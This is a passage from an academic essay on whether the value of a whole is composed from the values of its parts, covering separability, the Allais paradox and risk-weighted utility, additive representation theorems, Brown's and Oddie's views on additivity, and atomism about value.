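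| Outcome B | k at 30 (average 30) | i at 10, j at 20 (average 15) | 45 |

Each person has one unit less in B, but both averages are higher because moving j removes the less happy of two people from the earlier period and adds someone happier than i to the later one. Grill's rule is separable across periods, since a higher average in one period always counts as an improvement. The rule therefore ranks B higher even though everyone is worse off in it, because individuals can move between periods.

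An averager might instead hope that separability fails only in unusual cases. Tarsney and Thomas prove a result that partly supports this. It concerns critical-level utilitarianism, a separable theory that adds up the amount by which each person's welfare exceeds a critical level c. If the people unaffected by a choice are numerous enough and have average welfare c, then whenever this theory ranks one option above another, the average view does too. In the example with ten bystanders at welfare 1, one person at 6 contributes 5, while two people at 5 contribute 4 each, for a total of 8, which is why the pair won. By Tarsney and Thomas's formula, even a single bystander at 1 is enough, and the averages confirm this, since the average is 3.5 with the one person at 6 and about 3.67 with the pair.

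The result has large practical consequences, because the number of past people and animals is vast. Tarsney and Thomas consider ten billion people at welfare 1. We could raise them to 2 or add n new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, the average view favours raising the ten billion, however large n is. With a large enough background population at welfare 0, each new person counts for 1.5, and creating ten billion of them is better than raising the existing ones. But the Egyptology objection is as strong as before, because the critical level is the average welfare of the bystanders, and the couple still need to know how happy the Egyptians were.

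### Lives that improve

Velleman's preference for lives that get better over time need not conflict with separability. Let a be a person's welfare in the first half of life and b their welfare in the second. The rule V = a + 2b counts later welfare double, so an improving life with a = 1 and b = 3 has a value of 7, and the reverse life has a value of 5. Yet more welfare in either half always makes the life better, so each half is separable from the other. Raibley reports a similar view from Michael Slote, who thinks that a good may be greater because it comes late in life.

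A rule that rewards the improvement itself can have a different structure. Consider

V = a + b + 2max(0, b − a),

which adds a bonus of twice the improvement if the second half is better than the first, and no bonus otherwise. Suppose we raise a from 2 to 3. If b = 1, V rises from 3 to 4. If b = 3, V falls from 7 to 6, because the happier first half wipes out the bonus. The first half is therefore not separable from the second. The second half is separable from the first, since raising b never reduces the bonus. Compositionality survives because V is a function of a and b.

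The fall from 7 to 6 suggests the best argument for separability in lives. Suppose parents could give their daughter a happier childhood without affecting the rest of her life. Under this rule, they might have to refuse to do this for her sake. It is hard to see how making some of her years better for her, and none worse, could make her life worse for her.

A friend of improvement can reply that the bonus was too large. If it is only half the improvement, raising a by one unit costs at most half a unit of bonus, and the life always gets better on balance. The same holds for a life in three stages with welfare a, b and c:

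V = a + b + c + ½max(0, b − a) + ½max(0, c − b).

More welfare at any stage now makes the life better whatever the other stages are like, so the rule is weakly separable, but it still isn't strongly separable. If the last stage has welfare 0, starting with 1 and then 4 gives a total of 6.5, while starting with 5 and then 1 gives 6. If the last stage has welfare 6, the totals are 13.5 and 14.5. Whether an early improvement makes up for less welfare in the first two stages therefore depends on how the life ends. The parents' case refutes an extreme preference for improvement but not a moderate one, so strong separability needs a different argument.

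Hedonists have an argument for separability across times. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that if pleasure is all that matters in a life, a person's preference between two ways of distributing pleasure over some days should not depend on how much pleasure there is on other days. Raibley names Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley as the best-known defenders of this kind of view. They can explain why an improving life seems better than a declining one by saying that we have confused a good story with a good life, or overlooked some good in one of the lives. Another work called *Well-Being and Time* similarly holds that the narrative of a life matters only when it affects experience. But the hedonist argument gives no reason to accept separability to someone who denies that pleasure is the only good. Velleman thinks that how well a person is doing at a moment depends on that moment alone,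 while the value of a period also depends on how its moments fit together.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also defends separability more generally. If someone wants happiness for its own sake, then more happiness should be an improvement when everything else that person cares about stays the same. A violation of separability would show only that our list of what the person cares about was incomplete. For lives, this means adding improvement to the list as a third item. But b and the improvement b − a together fix a, so nobody can raise a while both of the others stay the same. The new list avoids the original violation only because the comparison that produced it is now impossible.

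Other views of the shape of a life also violate separability but preserve compositionality. Broome, as Raibley reports, mentions the idea that the only point of life is to live very well once. The value of a life would then be the welfare of its best period. Improving an ordinary year would make that year better but not the life, so the ranking of years would disagree with the ranking of lives. Dale Dorsey's different approach, in his treatment of long projects, keeps the order of good and bad times irrelevant. He counts an achievement that spans many years as an additional good that belongs to no single moment, which gives up the division of a life into moments.

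The philosopher Ben Bramble rejects the idea of a person's welfare at a time. In the University of Liverpool's *Featured Research*, he argues that when we say how well off someone was last year, we can mean only how much that year's events contributed to their lifetime wellbeing. If he is right, saying that the ranking of years agrees with the ranking of lives adds nothing, because we already rank the years by what they contribute to the life. We could still ask whether the ranking of years stays the same when the rest of the life changes.

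Economists often assume separability across times without arguing for it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Population, separability, and discounting*, giving less weight to later wellbeing makes good sense only if all wellbeing has a date, and this implies separability across times. That assumption makes it hard to account for the value of extending people's lives. This was the difficulty with Broome's two histories of a tiny country.

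### Gambles and the sure-thing principle

The sure-thing principle is a separability condition on the parts of a gamble, which are the prizes it pays in different states of the world. If two gambles pay the same prize in some states, those states should not affect which gamble is better, whatever the shared prize is. Expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the sum of each prize's utility times its probability, satisfies the principle because a shared prize adds the same amount to both sums.

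In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate it. The easiest way to see why is to use a lottery with a hundred tickets, as Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, does. With the amounts in Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the four gambles are:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
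| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, since the chance of winning is nearly the same and the prize is much larger. Most also prefer L4 to L3, since L4 guarantees a million. But L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, as do L3 and L4. On tickets 1 to 11, L3 pays the same as L1, and L4 pays the same as L2. The two choices therefore differ only in the size of the shared prize on tickets 12 to 100.

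No utilities for the prizes can make both preferences fit expected utility theory. Preferring L1 to L2 requires 0.1u($5m) + 0.01u($0) to be greater than 0.11u($1m), and preferring L4 to L3 requires it to be smaller. The preferences violate only strong separability, because someone who has them can still agree that a better prize on any one ticket makes any gamble better. But their ranking of combinations of prizes on the other tickets changes with the shared prize, just as the renter's ranking of size and location changed with the rent.

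Lara Buchak thinks that such preferences can be rational. She distinguishes two reasons for preferring a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be certain of getting something. Expected utility theory can explain Bob's preference only as it explains Alice's, by assuming that extra money is worth less and less to him. Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. If a person would refuse an even gamble between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, the theory implies that they would also refuse an even gamble in which they could lose $1,000, however much they could gain, though few people are that cautious.

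Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. We start with the utility of the worst prize and add each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two prizes this gives

u(worse) + r(p)[u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better prize. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives an even chance of an improvement a weight of only a quarter.

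Suppose the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. L1 is then worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, and L2 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. L4 is worth 1, since it guarantees $1 million. L3 offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901. The rule therefore yields the common preferences, L1 over L2 and L4 over L3. Expected utility with the same numbers would favour L3 over L4, by 1.09 to 1.

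Compositionality holds when the parts are individual tickets. The chances are the same for all the gambles, so one function takes the utilities of the prizes on the hundred tickets to the utility of the gamble. But compositionality fails when the parts are smaller gambles. Consider a gamble on tickets 1 to 11 alone, which pays nothing on ticket 1 and $5 million on the others. Its risk-weighted utility is (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. A sure prize with the same utility is equally good, so if compositionality held, exchanging one for the other would make no difference to a larger gamble. But when tickets 12 to 100 each pay $1 million, including the smaller gamble gives L3, with a utility of 0.9901, while including the sure prize gives a gamble with a utility of about 1.008. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* discusses Briggs's related complaint that parts of a gamble lack stable utilities,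 which makes decisions harder to simplify.

The argument for treating gambles as separable is that their prizes can't complement each other as gloves do. A person can wear both gloves, but only one ticket wins, so nobody can collect the prizes for both ticket 1 and ticket 50. If ticket 1 wins, the prize on ticket 50 is never received, and it seems unable to make the prize on ticket 1 any better or worse. Buchak can accept this and still reject the principle. Before the draw, the person is choosing a means to their ends, and whether it guarantees a million is a fact about the gamble as a whole. The fact that the prizes don't interact after the draw therefore doesn't determine how cautious a person should be before it.

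Defenders of separability can also try to accommodate the Allais preferences by describing the prizes more finely. Getting nothing from L3, after turning down a certain million, might be worse than getting nothing from L1. This makes the utility of a prize depend on the gamble that contains it. Buchak objects that if we may redescribe prizes without limit, we can attribute almost any utilities to anyone. She also examines Richard Pettigrew's more disciplined method. For a gamble whose prizes have ordinary utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6, it yields new utilities of 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best prize gets the lowest utility. Subtracting 3 from all the ordinary utilities changes none of the person's preferences, yet it puts the best prize back above the worst. Utilities that change in this way can reproduce the person's choices, but they can hardly measure how much the person wants each prize.

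*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives additive separability across both individuals and risky states from two weak dominance conditions, one for each, without assuming expected utility theory. A dominance condition requires, roughly, that an option count as better if it is better in every respect of some kind. Anyone who rejects separability across individuals or across states must therefore reject one of these conditions or another premise of the theorem.

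The most troubling argument against Buchak concerns choices made in stages. Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that people who violate the principle can end up with a dominated strategy, one that does worse in every state than some available alternative. The utilities above produce such a case. A person who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² prefers L4 to L3. Before choosing, they can find out whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven, and they receive a small bonus, worth 0.001, if they do. If the ticket is among the first eleven, L3 now offers ten chances in eleven of $5 million, which is worth about 1.65, while L4 is worth 1, so they will switch to L3. If the ticket is not among the first eleven, both gambles pay $1 million.

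Someone who foresees this knows that accepting the information means ending up with L3 and the bonus, worth 0.9911, so they will turn down both the information and the bonus and take L4, worth 1. But they could have accepted the bonus and then chosen L4, which would have left them better off whichever ticket won.

Buchak's reply depends on what counts as an option. If a person at each time can decide only what to do at that time, then L4 with the bonus was never an option, because the later self would not cooperate. The result is unfortunate in the same way as a bad outcome between two people who each chose sensibly given what the other would do. If instead a person can settle on a plan and keep to it, they can take the bonus and stay with L4, which avoids a dominated strategy. Buchak thinks this may be the better view for anyone who sees more unity between a person's past and future selves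 than between two people. But on this view, a person who learns that the winning ticket is among the first eleven must stick with a gamble worth 1 and give up one that they now value at 1.65.

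## Additivity: whether the utilities of the parts sum to that of the whole

Utility is additive for wholes with two parts if

U(x, y) = U(x) + U(y).

Additive utilities are compositional, since F is addition. They are also separable, because replacing a part with a better version raises the total by the same amount whatever the other parts are like. Separable utilities need not be additive, although a change of scale can sometimes make them so.

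### Sums and scales

Suppose a meal has utility m for someone, a concert has utility e, and an evening with both has utility

(1 + m)(1 + e) − 1.

Multiplying out gives m + e + me, which is not the sum of m and e. A meal worth 1 and a concert worth 3 make an evening worth 7, not 4. But logarithms give an additive scale with the same ranking, as they did for wealth multiplied by height. If we add 1 to every utility and take logarithms to base 2, the meal is worth 1, the concert 2 and the evening 3. This works as long as every utility is above −1.

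Many other rules for combining utilities also become addition once the utilities are rescaled. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which studies players who face several games at once, applies a theorem of János Aczél about rules that combine two numbers into one. If such a rule is continuous and strictly increasing in both numbers, and combining three numbers gives the same result however we group them, then some rescaling turns the rule into addition. If utilities only represent a ranking, it makes no difference whether we describe such a rule as addition or as something else.

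The choice of scale does matter if utilities measure strength of desire. Consider a choice between the concert for certain and an even chance of the whole evening or nothing. On the original scale, the gamble has an expected utility of 3.5 and the concert 3. On the logarithmic scale, the gamble has 1.5 and the concert 2. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers the gamble can't have the logarithmic utilities, even though both scales rank the meal, the concert and the evening in the same order.

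Additivity also requires a fixed zero, as Brown points out. If two parts are worth 2 and 3 and the whole is worth 5, doubling every number preserves the sum, but adding 10 to every number doesn't, since 12 and 13 do not make 15. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method lets us assign zero to any reward we like, so we can't tell from choices among gambles alone whether utility is additive. To tell, we also need a natural zero, such as the utility of a part that makes no difference to any whole.

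Carlson (2016), in *Organiska helheter och kontextualism om finalt värde*, draws a stronger conclusion from the theory of measurement. He holds that a claim about sums is meaningful only if it is true on every scale that correctly represents the things measured. If one correct scale gives two parts 3 and 2 and their whole 5, and another gives them 4 and 3 and the whole 5, it is meaningless to say that the whole is worth the sum of its parts. Carlson argues that we can meaningfully add values only if the value of every whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, so Moore's claim that some wholes differ from that sum would be either false or meaningless. But if desires have strengths independently of how their objects combine, a correct scale must represent those strengths too, and Moore's claim could be both meaningful and true.

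### Debreu's theorem

A ranking of wholes has an additive scale if we can assign numbers to the versions of each part so that the sums put the wholes in the right order. For n parts, the scale has the form

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ).

Debreu (1960) showed when such a scale exists in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Wakker (1988) proves a slightly more general version in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, for wholes with at least three parts that affect the ranking. The versions of each part must vary without gaps, as amounts of money do, and every combination of versions must be available. Under these conditions, a ranking has a continuous additive scale if and only if it is complete, transitive, continuous and strongly separable. Continuity means, roughly, that a better whole stays better when either whole changes very slightly.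 The additive scale is unique except for its unit and zero.

A ranking alone can yield amounts. Suppose a renter ranks flats that differ only in size and distance from the office. For this renter, a flat of 50 square metres an hour away is exactly as good as one of 40 square metres half an hour away, and a flat of 65 square metres an hour away is exactly as good as one of 50 square metres half an hour away. The increases from 40 to 50 and from 50 to 65 each make up for the same extra half hour, so they count as equal steps on the scale for size. Continuity ensures that there are sizes that exactly make up for the half hour.

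*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the uniqueness of the scale to answer economists who think that utilities represent only an order. If rational preferences are strongly separable and their proper representation is additive, then only the unit and the zero are arbitrary. The second condition is less well supported. Someone could desire the evening 7 times as much as the meal, even though the additive scale for their ranking makes it worth only 3 times as much. The theorem shows that an additive scale exists, but not that it measures the strength of anyone's desires.

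### Why two parts need more

With only two parts, separability isn't enough. An additive scale also requires double cancellation:

If (A₁, B₂) is at least as good as (A₂, B₁), and (A₂, B₃) is at least as good as (A₃, B₂), then (A₁, B₃) is at least as good as (A₃, B₁).

On an additive scale, the first condition means that the step from B₁ to B₂ is worth at least as much as the step from A₁ to A₂. The second means the same for the steps from B₂ to B₃ and from A₂ to A₃. So the two B steps together are worth at least as much as the two A steps together, which is the conclusion. In symbols, the conditions are a₁ + b₂ ≥ a₂ + b₁ and a₂ + b₃ ≥ a₃ + b₂. Adding them and cancelling a₂ and b₂ gives a₁ + b₃ ≥ a₃ + b₁.

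Suppose a diner ranks the nine meals that combine three starters with three main courses, with 9 as the best:

| | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A₂ | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| A₃ | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so each course is separable from the other. But (A₁, B₂) is better than (A₂, B₁), by 3 to 2, and (A₂, B₃) is better than (A₃, B₂), by 8 to 7, while (A₁, B₃) is worse than (A₃, B₁), by 4 to 5. This violates double cancellation. Changing the scale can't help, because double cancellation depends only on how the meals are ranked. The diner's utilities can be compositional, with the table itself as F, but no assignment of numbers to the courses gives sums that rank the meals correctly.

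Wakker shows that for two parts, Debreu's other conditions guarantee an additive scale if we add a version of double cancellation that replaces "at least as good as" with "exactly as good as" throughout. A third part makes this condition unnecessary, because we can measure changes in the other two against it.

Let the A's be sizes of flat and the B's locations, and let the third part be rent. Suppose that at some rent (A₁, B₂) is exactly as good as (A₂, B₁), and (A₂, B₃) is exactly as good as (A₃, B₂). Suppose also that a rent cut of £100 exactly makes up for having size A₁ instead of A₂. If the ranking is strongly separable, the cut does so at every location. Then (A₁, B₁) with the cut is as good as (A₂, B₁), which is as good as (A₁, B₂). The same cut therefore makes up for having location B₁ instead of B₂, whatever the size. So (A₁, B₃) with the cut is as good as (A₂, B₃), and (A₃, B₁)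 with the cut is as good as (A₃, B₂). Since (A₂, B₃) and (A₃, B₂) are equally good, (A₁, B₃) and (A₃, B₁) are equally good when both have the cut. By strong separability, they are also equally good without it.

The proof depends on a rent cut of exactly the right size, which may not exist if rents come in only a few amounts. Finite sets of versions are therefore harder to handle. Wakker notes that in the finite case, the necessary and sufficient conditions for an additive scale form an infinite sequence, which nobody can test in a straightforward way.

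### Propositions that overlap

Weirich applies utility to propositions, such as the proposition that someone is happy. It might seem natural to call utility additive if the value of a conjunction is always the sum of the values of the propositions it joins:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y).

Brown uses the name naive additivity for the claim that v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y) for any propositions X and Y, and credits the philosopher Graham Oddie with showing that it is absurd. If Y is the same proposition as X, then "X and Y" is also the same proposition, as "she is happy and she is happy" is the proposition that she is happy. So v(X) = v(X) + v(X), which is possible only if v(X) = 0. Every proposition therefore has value 0, and nothing is better than anything else.

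The naive rule counts X twice, just as the table of flats counted location three times. Two different propositions can also overlap. Brown treats a proposition as part of any proposition that entails it. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both entail "she is virtuous or happy", so the disjunction is part of both, and adding their values counts its value twice.

Brown's repair is to add to the value of X only the value of what Y requires beyond X:

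v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y).

"Not-X or Y" is true whenever X is false, so it does not overlap with X, and together with X it entails Y. If Y is the same as X, the second term is the value of "not-X or X", a logical truth. The equation then implies only that a logical truth has zero value, which is quite reasonable.

### Working backwards from the wholes

Brown argues that this repaired additivity puts no constraint at all on the values of complete outcomes. Suppose an athlete is certain to win a medal, and gold is worth 6, silver 4 and bronze 2. To say that the medal is gold is to say that it is not silver and not bronze. The propositions that rule out just one medal are the smallest parts, or atoms, in Brown's framework. Additivity therefore requires

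v(not silver) + v(not bronze) = 6,
v(not gold) + v(not bronze) = 4,
v(not gold) + v(not silver) = 2.

These equations have exactly one solution. "Not gold" is worth 0, "not silver" 2 and "not bronze" 4.

The same method works for any finite number n of outcomes, if n is at least two, whatever their values. The value of ruling out an outcome is the outcomes' total value divided by n − 1, minus that outcome's own value. With the medals, the total is 12 and half of it is 6, so ruling out the outcomes worth 6, 4 and 2 has values of 0, 2 and 4 respectively. We can therefore make value additive, whatever values the outcomes have, by choosing suitable values for the parts.

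Some philosophers hold that a proposition is exactly as good as its negation is bad. Together with Brown's additivity, this implies that the values of all the outcomes sum to zero. But we can satisfy this condition by subtracting the average value from each outcome's value, which changes the medals' values from 6, 4 and 2 to 2, 0 and −2 and preserves their order and the differences between them.

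Brown concludes that additivity matters only if at least some parts can exist without the wholes that contain them. One can cut a painting in half and hang either half on a wall, so it matters how good each half is. If the painting is good because its halves contrast, additivity is probably false, since neither half has that contrast on its own. But a proposition such as "not gold" can't be true on its own. If it is true, either "silver" or "bronze" must be true as well, and Brown thinks that only the values of these complete outcomes matter in practice. In his example, whether you want it to be true that you win the lottery or are killed depends on which of the two would happen.

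Even if Brown is right about propositions, additivity remains a serious question for many of the things this debate is about. Gloves, items in a shopping basket and team members can all exist without the rest of the whole. So can the introduction to a song, one of Brown's own examples, since a band could play just that and stop.

The argument about propositions also faces an objection from Wolfgang Schwarz. In *On Brown on the composition of value*, he argues that if all complete outcomes are equally good, every proposition about which of them occurs should be just as good. Brown's additivity is incompatible with this. Suppose gold, silver and bronze are each worth 6. The total is then 18, and "not gold" is worth 18/2 − 6 = 3. But "not gold" means silver or bronze, and it is hard to see why anyone should want "silver or bronze" only half as much as either medal.

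Schwarz prefers a rule from Richard Jeffrey, which makes the value of a disjunction the average of the values of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose winning the lottery is worth 10 and being killed is worth −100. If there is a 99% chance that you are killed, given that one of the two happens, the disjunction is worth −98.9. With the original medals, "not gold" must be worth between 2 and 4 on this rule, not 0.

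Brown could reply that Jeffrey's values depend on probabilities, whereas he himself is concerned with intrinsic value. This answers the lottery example but not the equal medals case, where the average is 6 whatever the probabilities are. He can still say that the values of incomplete propositions don't matter. But anyone who thinks of utility as strength of desire must treat these values as facts about what the agent wants, and so cannot choose them to make the utilities add up.

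A related objection is that the values of the parts should explain the value of the whole as well as sum to it. A good holiday, for example, is good because of the good things in it, so it is cheating to derive their values from the value of the holiday. Brown replies that he is discussing only whether the numbers fit. He adds that the explanatory view is implausible, since atomic propositions contain the least information and evaluation should start from more. This is a good reason not to explain the value of gold by the values of "not silver" and "not bronze", but a much weaker reason not to explain the value of a life by the happiness and friendship in it. People care about happiness and friendship before they have compared any whole lives, so we can check whether the values of these parts add up to the value of the whole.

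### Virtue, happiness and contrast arguments

Brown uses a view attributed to Kant to test whether additivity is compatible with substantive moral claims. On this view, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy than happy. We can give the four outcomes these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

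Happiness adds 2 to the value of the outcome if the person is virtuous and subtracts 2 if the person is vicious. If virtue and happiness are the parts, the ranking is not separable, so it has no additive scale. Brown's additivity allows any values for complete outcomes, including these four.

Oddie also makes the values additive by dividing the outcomes differently. On this division, a person gets their just deserts if they are virtuous and happy or vicious and unhappy. If virtue is worth 4, just deserts are worth 2, and vice and undeserved fortunes are worth 0, the sums are 6 for the virtuous and happy, 4 for the virtuous and unhappy, 2 for the vicious and unhappy, and 0 for the vicious and happy. These are the values in the table.

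Oddie counts value as additive if it is additive for at least one division into independent features, meaning that each version of one feature can occur with each version of the others. Some valuations fail this test. Suppose someone thinks an outcome has value only if the person is both virtuous and happy, and that the other three combinations of virtue and happiness are equally bad. Any division of these four outcomes must use two features with two versions each. Call the versions in the good outcome X and Y. If value were additive, Y would have to be worth more than not-Y, since the good outcome is better than the one with X and not-Y. But Y and not-Y would also have to be worth the same, since not-X with Y is exactly as good as not-X with not-Y.

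Brown thinks Oddie's requirement is arbitrary. Two independent features with two versions each give four outcomes, and a feature with two versions and one with three give six. No such combination gives exactly five outcomes, or any other prime number. The three medals therefore fail Oddie's test however much each is worth. Brown doesn't see why the number of outcomes should decide whether value is additive.

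Additivity also matters in arguments about the morality of killing. James Rachels compared two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One drowns his cousin, and the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels concluded that if the first man's behaviour is no worse than the second's, killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) calls such reasoning a contrast argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he objects that it works only if a factor that matters anywhere makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. He thinks that this in turn rests on the idea that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions.

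The view attributed to Kant shows how a contrast argument can go wrong. Someone who compared only virtuous people would find that happiness makes an outcome better, and would wrongly infer that it does so for the vicious too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more direct problem for Rachels. If killing does seem worse than letting die in another, equally well-matched pair of cases, the same reasoning would prove both that killing is worse in itself and that it is not.

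The entry also raises the question of why the contributions should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication. But Rachels needs only separability. If killing is separable from the other features of a case and makes no difference in one pair of cases, it makes no difference in any. A multiplicative rule with only positive factors would therefore also serve him. If a factor can be zero, however, multiplication is no longer separable, because when one factor is zero, changing the others leaves the product at zero.

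Brown suggests that "naive additive fallacy" would be a better name for Kagan's target. Under the repaired rule, the difference in value between a happy and an unhappy virtuous person is the value of "vicious or happy" minus the value of "vicious or unhappy", rather than the value of "happy" minus the value of "unhappy". For a vicious person, the difference is the value of "virtuous or happy" minus the value of "virtuous or unhappy", so the two differences need not be equal. Kagan's criticism therefore does not refute Brown's additivity, but Brown's additivity cannot support a contrast argument either.

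### Additivity as a guide to what we value

Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, treats additivity as a rule for working out what someone values for its own sake, rather than as a hypothesis that examples could refute. He likes cycling and listening to music, but not both at once, because then he can't focus on either. So he must also care about being able to focus. If cycling and music were all he cared about, he thinks, he would have to want both together. Similarly, the view attributed to Kant suggests that we also care about people getting what they deserve.

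Schwarz says that the real requirement behind the addition rule is separability, and that a violation of separability shows only that our list of what matters is incomplete. Given separability and some technical conditions, we can choose a scale on which the values add up. This does not imply that twice as much money is twice as good. If each extra pound matters less than the one before, the value of wealth might be its logarithm, which could still be one term in a sum.

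Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* discusses a similar move in the theory of reasons for action. In an example from John Horty, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose you should run if it is both hot and raining, or neither, but stay in if it is only hot or only raining. No fixed weights for heat and rain give this result. Defenders of additivity can reply that heat and rain matter only because they affect how unpleasant the run would be, and that only ultimate reasons, such as this unpleasantness, need to add up. Keeling grants that this reply is not obviously ad hoc.

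If we can add to the list whenever the rule fails, nothing could count against the rule. Oddie's test excludes the view that only virtuous happiness has value, but suppose we list virtue, happiness and just deserts together. Let virtue be worth 2 and vice 0, and let happiness and just deserts each be worth 1 if present and −1 if absent. Virtuous happiness is then worth 4, and each of the other three outcomes is worth 0. With suitable numbers, these three items can produce any values for the four outcomes. Any two of the items settle the third, as when we added improvement to the two halves of a life, so none can vary alone. The sum also implies that someone who values only virtuous happiness wants happiness as such, which they don't.

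Schwarz accepts that his rule is compatible with any values for complete outcomes. As a last resort, we can treat the complete outcome as the only thing valued for its own sake, and a sum with one term is trivially additive. He points out that most people's values aren't like this, since they want things for particular features. Brown complains that the choice of features is arbitrary. Schwarz says he is not sure how to respond, but he denies that we have only overall judgements about complete outcomes to go on. He seems right about focus and just deserts. A person who cares about focus will also turn the music off to read, and a person who cares about desert will object when a cheat wins a prize. The rule is useful when such further evidence supports adding a new item, but empty when we add the item only to make the sums work.

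A reader's comment on Schwarz's essay raises a further problem with his appeal to technical conditions. The main condition, restricted solvability, applies when one version of a part makes a whole at least as good as some target and another version makes it at most as good. It requires that some version make the whole exactly as good as the target. The flat sizes that exactly made up for half an hour's travel are an example.

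The reader worries that the items Schwarz adds may violate this condition. Suppose an item combines how happy a person is with whether they deserve it, and that the happiness of the deserving always matters more. The item might contribute between 10 and 20 if the person is deserving, and between −1 and 1 if they are not. Its possible contributions then have a gap between 1 and 10, so no version of the item can match an outcome that would require a contribution of 5. Whether such gaps exist is a moral question, though the condition looks mathematical. Wakker makes a similar point about continuity, which has no empirical content by itself but may have some when combined with other conditions.

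The reader suggests filling the gaps with imaginary versions, finding an additive scale for the larger set, and then removing the imaginary versions. Schwarz agrees that the condition may therefore not be a serious constraint. But the suggestion works only if the original ranking already has an additive scale, because removing versions from an additive ranking doesn't change the remaining sums. Adding starters or main courses could not give the diner's nine meals an additive scale, because those meals would still violate double cancellation.

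A better reply is that not every item has to be free of gaps. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that at least three components must satisfy solvability for separability to imply an additive scale without double cancellation, and gives examples with fewer solvable components in which no additive scale exists. Gaps in the value of desert therefore threaten additivity less for someone who also cares about, say, health, wealth and leisure, each of which can vary smoothly, than for someone who cares only about virtue and desert.

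## Atomism: whether value is built from indivisible parts

Atomism, in Weirich's sense, is the claim that value is ultimately built from indivisible parts. A life divides into years, days and hours, and the pleasure of an hour divides into the pleasures of its minutes. If the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, it is natural to suppose that this division must eventually reach parts that cannot be divided further.

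Other writers use the word for different claims. Brown's *The Composition of Reasons* (2013) applies it to reasons for action, such as the fact that a drink is cheap or good for your health. Brown thinks that several reasons together make up a larger reason, and he calls the view that the smallest reasons are fundamental "Atomism". Each of the claims that share the name needs a different defence:

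| Source | Claim | What a defender must show |
|---|---|---|
| Weirich | The parts from which utility is built are indivisible | Division comes to an end, and the utilities of the last parts settle all the others |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | A good thing is equally good in any surroundings | Even pleasure in someone else's pain is, as pleasure, as good as any other |
| Raibley | We can understand a whole through its parts and their intrinsic properties | Relations between the parts add nothing |
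| Brown | The smallest reasons are fundamental | Two people who weigh reasons consistently can't agree on all the smallest ones and disagree on a larger one |

The encyclopedia's claim is invariance, which is independent of Weirich's claim. Someone may think that an hour of pleasure is equally good in any life and also that time is infinitely divisible.

Raibley divides his version of atomism about well-being into three theses. First, how well a person is doing at a moment explains how well they do over longer periods, and not the reverse. Second, how well they are doing at a moment depends only on what happens at that moment. Third, well-being over a longer period is a simple function of well-being in the smallest intervals that we can evaluate, whatever their order. Raibley leaves open how long these intervals are.

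### Basic value and double counting

Philosophers began to look for the most basic bearers of value to avoid counting the same good twice, as happens if we add up three goods and then add their pairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Harman was one of the first to discuss the problem explicitly, in 1967. He proposed that only some parts have basic intrinsic value, and only these belong in the sum. The pairs are also good, but their value derives from the basic values.

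*Towards an Account of Basic Final Value* (Perrine 2023) gives a subtler example. George drinks his favourite beer after work. It is then true that he experiences some pleasure, that he experiences some pleasure in his beer, and that he experiences a great deal of pleasure in his beer. Each of these three facts seems good, but there is only one pleasure, so adding their values would count it three times. We can make the same mistake with instrumental value if we credit drinking the beer with each of the three facts it brings about.

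The distinction also helps hedonists state their view. They can say that only pleasures have basic value, and that a life or an evening with friends is good because of the pleasures in it. If they said instead that only states consisting purely of pleasure are good for their own sake, then, as Perrine points out, a pleasant evening with friends would not be good for its own sake, because it also includes wine and a game of cards.

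Feldman (2000), in *Basic Intrinsic Value*, made the idea more precise. On his account, a basic state attributes an exact amount of a valuable property to a particular person at a particular time, and contains no other information. Raibley gives the example of Jones being happy to degree 12 at noon on 25 March 2000. For Feldman, a hedonist, the value of a life is the sum of the values of all such states about the person who lives it.

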